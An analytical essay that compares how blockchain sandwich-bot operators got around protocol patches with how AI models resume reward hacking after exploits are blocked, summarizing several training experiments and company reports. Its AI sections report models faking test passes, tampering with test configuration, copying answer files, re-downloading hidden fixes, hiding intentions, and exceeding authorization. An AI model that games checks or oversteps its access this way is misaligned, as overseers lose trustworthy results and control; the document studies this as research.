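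Alchian thought that real firms also adapt deliberately, by copying successful rivals and by trial and error. The operator of all seven private-trade bots on Ethereum clearly planned ahead, and so did the operator of nine of the bots on Tron. Heimbach and colleagues add that four of those nine have addresses that start with the same characters, which an operator can get only by generating addresses in bulk until some match.

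But sandwich bots made nearly all their money on Solana, so the clearest evidence of planning comes from a very small part of the market.

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that people use "optimization" for two very different things. Selection tries many candidates and keeps the best, while control steers a single course of action, as a thermostat does. A population of bots that survive or disappear is a selection process. Training an AI system also involves selection, because it strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behavior, so the bots are a better model of training than of a finished system at work.

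Even that comparison needs care, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes this point in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Markets and training differ in such respects too, since people design new bots for a purpose, while training makes many small adjustments to one network.

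A designer who wants to know whether a harm will return doesn't need to know whether anyone searched for the new tactic. But a shift in the market's totals is weaker evidence than it looks for predicting what one agent will do.

### Rivals and shrinking profits

In Wang and colleagues' probing model, competition pushes searchers' expected profit to zero, which economists call rent dissipation. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) describes how part of the profit on Ethereum passes to builders and proposers. A single optimizer would have no rivals, so it could keep all the profit.

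Competition among searchers affects which workarounds are worth developing. Heimbach and colleagues found that, among the private trades exposed by Ethereum's discarded blocks, attackers paid 76% of their gross profit in fees if the trade had also reappeared in the public mempool, and 11% if it had not.

Suppose a new method would bring in $100,000 before fees but cost $30,000 to develop. At the lower rate, the developer would have $89,000 after fees and would go ahead. If rivals would soon copy the method and push fees up to the higher rate, the developer would have only $24,000 after fees even if it won every contest, which is less than the development cost. A patch that would fail against a lone agent could therefore hold in a crowded market.

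Rivals can also push a searcher away from the nearest strategy. If a close substitute is worth $100 a day but four bots already share it, a newcomer can expect about $20. The newcomer would do better with a less similar trade worth $50 a day that nobody else has found, whereas a lone agent would take the $100. So when searchers leave a blocked trade for something quite different, that is only weak evidence against the claim that a blocked optimizer moves to the nearest strategy.

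However, much of the market is less competitive than the zero-profit model suggests. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) argues that searchers' rewards on Ethereum are persistently concentrated, which raises barriers to entry. The largest sandwich bot on Tron faced no competition from August 2024 to February 2025. It had grossed $540,000 by mid-2026, more than three times as much as the next largest bot.

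In those first six months, that bot was about the closest thing to a lone optimizer in the data, and Tron's ordering rule did not stop it. Rent dissipation is a good reason not to use searchers' profits to predict a lone agent's gains, but it is not a reason to dismiss cases like this one.

### Changing the payoffs or changing the aim

Blockchain patches change which actions are profitable but not searchers' desire for profit. *Price of MEV* (2022) contrasts two chains that reward different tactics for the same goal. On Ethereum, searchers benefited from seeing as much of the mempool as possible and outbidding their rivals. On Polygon, where chance plays a larger part in how transactions spread through the network, they benefited from sending many copies of a transaction.

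Training can instead change what a model aims for, and Yudkowsky's penalties likewise change the AI's preferences. This may not affect its choice. Let V(x) be a searcher's profit from strategy x before the patch, and D(x) the cost that the patch adds. The searcher picks the x that maximizes

V(x) − D(x).

Yudkowsky's AI maximizes U(x) + P(x), where P is negative for the penalized acts. If U = V and P = −D, the AI will choose the same strategy as a searcher who maximizes V(x) − D(x).

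The difference matters when a penalty depends on getting caught. Suppose a validator loses $1,000 for each sandwich a tracker detects, and the tracker detects 20% of them. The expected penalty is $200 per sandwich. If splitting the trades between wallets reduces detection to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $50. An AI with the penalty built into its preferences would lose the equivalent of $1,000 every time, whether or not anyone noticed, so it would gain nothing from the disguise. The behavior of attackers who hid from Solana's trackers or created new validators is therefore poor evidence about the kind of penalty Yudkowsky describes.

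External penalties also have to be large enough. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that monitoring and punishment work poorly when a rare opportunity is worth far more than usual, and they mention a $20 million loss from this kind of mismatch.

Training could in principle end a model's whole series of workarounds by changing what the model tries to do, whereas no blockchain patch will stop searchers from wanting money. For example, if developers penalized several kinds of deception, the model might come to avoid deception in general instead of switching to a close variant.

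But developers can penalize only the behavior they notice, so training might also teach a model to hide it. Experiments on trained models can show whether it does. Many other controls on AI agents, such as permissions, filters and monitors, don't change the agent's aims, just as blockchain patches don't change the searchers' aims. The market is therefore fairly good evidence about those controls but weak evidence about training.

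### Traders who never meant to serve users

Paradigm (2025), a crypto investment firm, described searchers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as independent, specialized actors. Blockworks says that code is the only law searchers need to consider. Unlike an AI system that was built to help users but learned the wrong goal, searchers have had a known goal from the start. The market therefore shows only how agents with a known goal respond to constraints, not how often AI systems learn the wrong one.

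For that narrower purpose, it helps that searchers openly seek profit. When a model behaves differently after a patch, its developers may not know whether its goal has changed or only its methods. We can rule out a change of goal for searchers, so a new tactic must come from a change in what is profitable or in what they know.

CoW Swap's solvers are a partial exception. CoW pays them to get users good prices and measures their work with scores and quotes, much as developers train a model on a reward that stands in for what they want. The inflated quotes look like specification gaming, but the solvers presumably knew what CoW wanted. An AI system might produce the same result through a misunderstanding, and the remedy could be different.

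### Limits on what searchers can try

A blockchain rejects any transaction that breaks its rules, and each attempt costs money. Designers can also make searching more expensive. Wang and colleagues note that Monad charges for the computation a transaction reserves instead of the amount it uses. A probe that reserves a million units of gas but stops after 100,000 would cost ten times as much as on a chain that charges the same price per unit used.

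Yudkowsky is concerned with agents that gain options as they become more capable. Searchers got most of their new options from outside, through new tokens, cheaper rollups, and data feeds that auction services had created for backrunning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI systems' exploits have become more sophisticated as the systems have improved, although results are mixed on whether the exploits have become more frequent.

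If searchers got around a patch despite limited money and strict protocol rules, a more capable agent could probably get around a similar one. If searchers gave up, that is much weaker evidence that a similar patch would stop the agent, because it might find a method they missed or couldn't afford.

The argument works only if the agent is more capable than the market. Thousands of people working separately can try many ideas at once, and one of them may find a workaround that a single AI agent of modest ability never would. Searchers' success is therefore better evidence about very capable future agents than about weak ones.

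### What the ledger records

Researchers know about most of these workarounds because blockchains recorded the trades. The records include failures, such as the 2,479 unprofitable attacks on private trades that Heimbach and colleagues found, and anyone can look up which other trades interfered. An AI agent that gets around a rule inside a company's own systems may leave no comparable record, so its developers could wrongly conclude that a patch had worked.

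A public ledger may also make workarounds spread faster, because a searcher can study a rival's successful trades and imitate them. The market would then respond more quickly than an agent working alone, which has nobody to copy. The difference is smaller if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, since they all start with the same skills.

AI developers can also run the same model on the same task many times, with and without the patch. This is impossible with a market: nobody can rerun February 2025 on Solana without Marinade's blocklist. Because of the ledger, the market provides unusually good evidence that workarounds occurred, but even a small experiment on a model might provide better evidence of what caused them.

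### Patchers who earn from extraction

Yudkowsky's programmers want the bad behavior to stop, but many of the people who write the rules on blockchains earn money from it. Validators and builders receive most of what searchers pay, and auction operators need a steady supply of trades and bids.

Sometimes the designers say so openly. Flashbots' *The Future of MEV is SUAVE* proposes a shared auction across several chains, and its aims include higher revenue for validators and better trades for users. In *MEV for AI people*, Daian tells validators to "Extract, extract, extract, and don't be ashamed", arguing that a network's security depends on it. The Block's *Flashbots co-founder warns of 'serious challenges' beyond MEV bots in departure letter* (2023) reported that when co-founder Alex Obadia left in June 2023, he wrote that the company had become an incumbent and now had to "protect the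 system against ourselves".

Sun and colleagues define MEV as the harm that results when the party that carries out everyone's commitments acts strategically.

They expect similar trouble among AI agents that cooperate through an intermediary. For example, agents might rely on someone to confirm how their counterparts were trained. That person could take a bribe to give a false report, and no single agent could prove it.

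Patches can also fail because of such conflicts. *Exploring paths to a decentralized, censorship-resistant, and non-predatory MEV Ecosystem* reports that FastLane, an MEV system on Polygon, stopped sandwich attacks, though the report thanks FastLane's developers. It also warns that validators could run their own sandwich bots and use the income to gain a larger share of the network. Marinade had a conflict too, because validators with income from sandwich attacks could offer its stakers higher returns.

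This weakens the market as evidence. Extraction may survive a patch because the optimizer was ingenious, or because the patcher chose a weak measure to avoid the expense of a strong one. AI companies also have commercial reasons to settle for quick fixes, so the conflict isn't unique to blockchains, but we would still want to separate the two explanations.

CoW paid solvers' rewards from its own fund, so it had every reason to stop pennying, but solvers went on to overbid after it banned the practice. This suggests that workarounds appear even when the patcher can only lose from them. When Jito Labs closed one of its own services, attacks fell sharply, which suggests that some attacks had persisted simply because nobody had cut off the information they relied on.

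### The three preconditions in the market

Yudkowsky's argument requires an optimizer that selects actions by a test that similar actions can also pass. The market meets this condition even if no searcher thinks ahead, because any bot that makes money can survive. But Alchian's version of the test is weaker than Yudkowsky's. A firm has to make a profit and do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't have to make the largest possible profit. A market can therefore keep using a mediocre tactic for a long time while a better one, more similar to the blocked tactic, goes unused. Yudkowsky's AI would presumably take the best option it can find.

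The domain must also have too many alternatives for designers to check them all. Blockchain trading as a whole does, but designers have sometimes isolated a part of it where they can account for every alternative. The batch of three orders in the earlier example can run in six sequences, and a batch of ten can run in more than 3.6 million. Designers don't have to check each sequence, because everyone trades at a single price that the sequence can't affect.

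Where trades in a batch shared a single price, profit from their order did not return, as we would expect where this precondition fails. The single price did not cover solvers' rewards, which solvers gamed repeatedly. Tron's rule was less complete because it removed the option of paying to go first but left open every way of arriving sooner.

Finally, the patchers must lack an exact test for what they want, as they clearly do for sandwich attacks. The number of attacks that Heimbach and colleagues count on Solana depends heavily on how specialized they require a bot to be, and we can't determine from the ledger which threshold is right. On Ethereum, only 68.5% of the private victims were alone in their sandwich. For the rest, the researchers can't say whose trade the attacker was after.

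Narrower aims can have exact tests. A slippage limit, for example, blocks any trade that would return less than the minimum the trader set. Attackers don't need to evade the limit, because they can profit while still meeting that minimum, leaving the trader with a worse price than they had hoped for.

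## What AI systems do when one exploit is blocked

Most of the patches and workarounds that AI developers have recorded involve reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to fool the tests instead of writing a correct program. CoW Swap's solvers did something similar when they inflated their quotes. But with an AI model, researchers can block the exploit, continue training, and measure what the same model does next.

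### Learning from a series of patches

Stuart Armstrong answered Yudkowsky's claim by proposing that AI systems learn from the patches. If a cleaning robot hurries and knocks over a white vase, its owners might forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and the same happens with other colors. Armstrong suggests having the robot learn what the patches are meant to prevent, so that it concludes it shouldn't break any vases. With enough varied patches, a system might infer rules very different from the patches themselves, such as "Don't imprison small children."

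A system that learns from patches has to infer the rule people had in mind, and it may infer a narrower one. After three patches against breaking white, blue and red vases, "break no vases" and "break no white, blue or red vases" fit the examples equally well. A preference for simple rules would help in this case, but not always. People write patches only for the damage they notice, so "break no vase if anyone will notice" also fits. Armstrong asked whether a system could learn enough from patches without just learning to manipulate people.

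Another reason for pessimism, according to Yudkowsky, is that human values have too many dimensions for a set of labeled mistakes to cover. But how far a model generalizes from a patch is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Two exploits blocked and one left open

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an openly available coding model, on programming-contest problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, ending the program early, or tampering with the tests' configuration file. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, checked whether each program worked. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80%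 on the incomplete tests but less than 10% on the complete ones.

By training step 180, about 40% of the model's solutions were hacks. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward, without telling it what had changed:

| Reward after step 180 | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the false-equality exploit still works | 61% use it |
| Only the configuration-file exploit still works | 54% use it |
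| Only the early-exit exploit still works | 49% use it |
| Complete tests | 3% |
| Random reward | 4% to 7% |

The original training run leveled off at about 65%, so blocking two of the three exploits made little difference. In each of the first three runs, the remaining exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. It was also a close substitute for the other two, since all three trick the same tests into accepting a program that doesn't work.

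However, the researchers left only one known exploit open at a time, so the experiment shows that the model used whatever remained but doesn't show that it would choose the most similar of several exploits. The model may also have been using the remaining exploit before the patch, in which case it only had to use that exploit more.

Switching to the complete tests nearly ended the hacking. But when the researchers restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, after taking 164 steps to reach that level the first time. Even when hacking had nearly stopped, the model could still explain, about as well as before, why the flawed tests would accept sample hacks.

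### Other routes to the same answer

Coding agents often train on real bugs from public software projects. The correct fix is already online, so an agent can copy it and pass the tests. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the parts of each project's history that could reveal the fix. Later in training, the agent began reconnecting the project to GitHub, which hosts the original, or downloading the history with other commands.

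This is a very close variant, because the agent copied the same fix and changed only how it obtained that fix. The timing also fits Yudkowsky's account, in which the relapse comes as the system becomes more capable. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a download tool. After inspecting the agent's work by hand, they considered the hacking "effectively eliminated", though they give no rates. *AuraForge* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which agents went on exploiting the rest of the change history after the changes that contained the answer were hidden.

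A later study by the Qwen team, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), does give rates. During training, a monitor checked each attempt against a list of known shortcuts and penalized those that used one. Across three sets of software tasks, the average share of attempts that used a listed shortcut fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. The share that solved the task without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, so legitimate solutions seem to have replaced much of the cheating.

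But the team had to keep updating the list during training because new shortcuts could appear as the model improved. The 1.3% figure also covers only listed shortcuts, so an agent that found an unlisted one would count as honest.

### A hundred rounds of written rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built something close to the long series of patches that Yudkowsky describes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, they trained another Qwen model to write plans that would score well under simulated regulations, such as those for drug patents or airline tickets. After each round, they turned every successful loophole into a new written rule, and a plan that broke any of these rules received no reward.

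In five of these simulations, training continued for 100 rounds, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Later plans often kept the old mechanism but adapted it to the wording of the patches. But most of the highest scores came early, so the later loopholes tended to be worth less. In a separate test, penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had had to close.

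The experiment gave a bonus to any plan that beat the best score so far, which encouraged this persistence. Another language model judged the plans, and nobody carried them out. The experiment is good evidence that narrowly written patches leave room for variants of the blocked exploit, but it can't show how often a model would use those variants in practice.

### When the exploit did not return

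In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, first in an ordinary setup and then in one with the known weaknesses removed. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The count covers six kinds of exploit, so a switch from one of these to another would still have been counted.

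In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found an answer file meant for the grader and copied the answers. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task honestly. Unlike a sandwich bot, a model can earn the same score from the intended behavior as from the exploit.

All 13 models exploited more often on versions of the tasks that required about twice as many steps, with the same exploits available. For example, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A patch that works on easy tasks may therefore be less effective on difficult ones.

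Thaman's models had finished training, so they could not learn from the patch. The most effective measure cut exploits by 41.5%, to about 3.8% of runs, although other weaknesses remained. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where training continued, the one remaining exploit became dominant. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that a partial patch is riskier during training than afterwards.

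### Fixes that reached beyond the patched exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for Armstrong's idea. In its experiments, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also rewrite the program that checked the answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, first trained on examples from another model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further training with rewards, it cheated on more than 96% of problems. When cheating reduced its reward, the rate stayed below 20%.

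The researchers then gave the model ordinary programming problems from two other collections, where they had never penalized anything. They counted cheating among the programs that passed the visible tests:

| Problem collection | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

On these problems, cheating meant copying the expected answers into the program rather than rewriting the checker, so penalizing one exploit had reduced a different one. But the original model had cheated on only 3% of the HumanEval programs, so this training had created the habit, and the penalty only partly prevented it. The penalty was also unusually complete, because the researchers could identify every false solution to the number puzzles.

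How far such lessons spread seems to depend on the model and the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%. A model that generalizes little from exploits might also generalize little from patches, though this experiment trained models only to cheat, not to stop. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that countermeasures also carried over to other kinds of hacking, most strongly between similar ones.

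Telling a model not to cheat is a less reliable patch. In results from the evaluation group METR, reproduced by MIRI, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking at 80%. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking in four models but didn't prevent it. Khalifa and colleagues' strictest prohibition suppressed cheating, but the model also stopped solving the puzzles. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions.

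OpenAI's newest results are encouraging but hard to interpret. MIRI reports that in July 2026, days after OpenAI patched an internal system that its models were exploiting, the models found another way to misuse it, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

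The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

### How the two kinds of evidence compare

The controlled experiments provide much better evidence of causes than blockchain data does. Beigi and colleagues started every run from the same model and changed only the reward, so market conditions and new entrants can't explain the results, though they might on a blockchain. The companies' reports are weaker evidence than the experiments, because developers often change several things at once and have an interest in showing that their fixes worked.

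Developers can also look for the next exploit themselves. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its developers used a "hack agent" to search their training environments for weaknesses, and kept fixing them until the agent found no more. A blockchain designer could also hire attackers, but couldn't reproduce the whole market for them to attack.

The market is more informative than the experiment by Beigi and colleagues about how far an exploiter moves when it has many alternatives. Attackers in the market could choose freely among tokens, pools and methods, while the model in the experiment had three exploits that the researchers had selected. The market evidence is also larger in scale. Thousands of bots carried out millions of attacks on Solana alone, compared with the experiment's test of patches on one model trained on 3,200 problems.

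The market record also covers a longer period than the AI studies. Beigi and colleagues followed their partial patches for 60 training steps, and even Liu and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds. On Ethereum, the operator who attacked private trades stopped for about nine months and then returned. But calendar time is a poor way to compare them, because a model in training can make thousands of attempts in a few hours. The number of serious attempts to get around a patch would be a better measure, but neither the ledger nor most of these studies provide it.

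Differences in incentives could make either searchers or models more prone to workarounds. A searcher pays for failed attempts, while a model whose exploit fails loses little beyond the reward it could have earned. But a model can often score just as well by doing the task honestly. Models may therefore look for workarounds on easy tasks less often than we would expect from the market. The market may be a better guide when the honest work is very hard or impossible.

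Neither body of evidence properly tests whether a blocked optimizer chooses the nearest alternative. Researchers could rank several exploits by similarity in advance, leave them all open until a model prefers one, and then block only that one. If the model does choose the nearest alternative, its use of the most similar exploit should rise first, even when a less similar one is just as easy and earns the same reward. EleutherAI has built a library of 26 kinds of exploit that could supply the alternatives. Each of the library's flawed checkers has only one weakness, so researchers would have to put several weaknesses in one checker.
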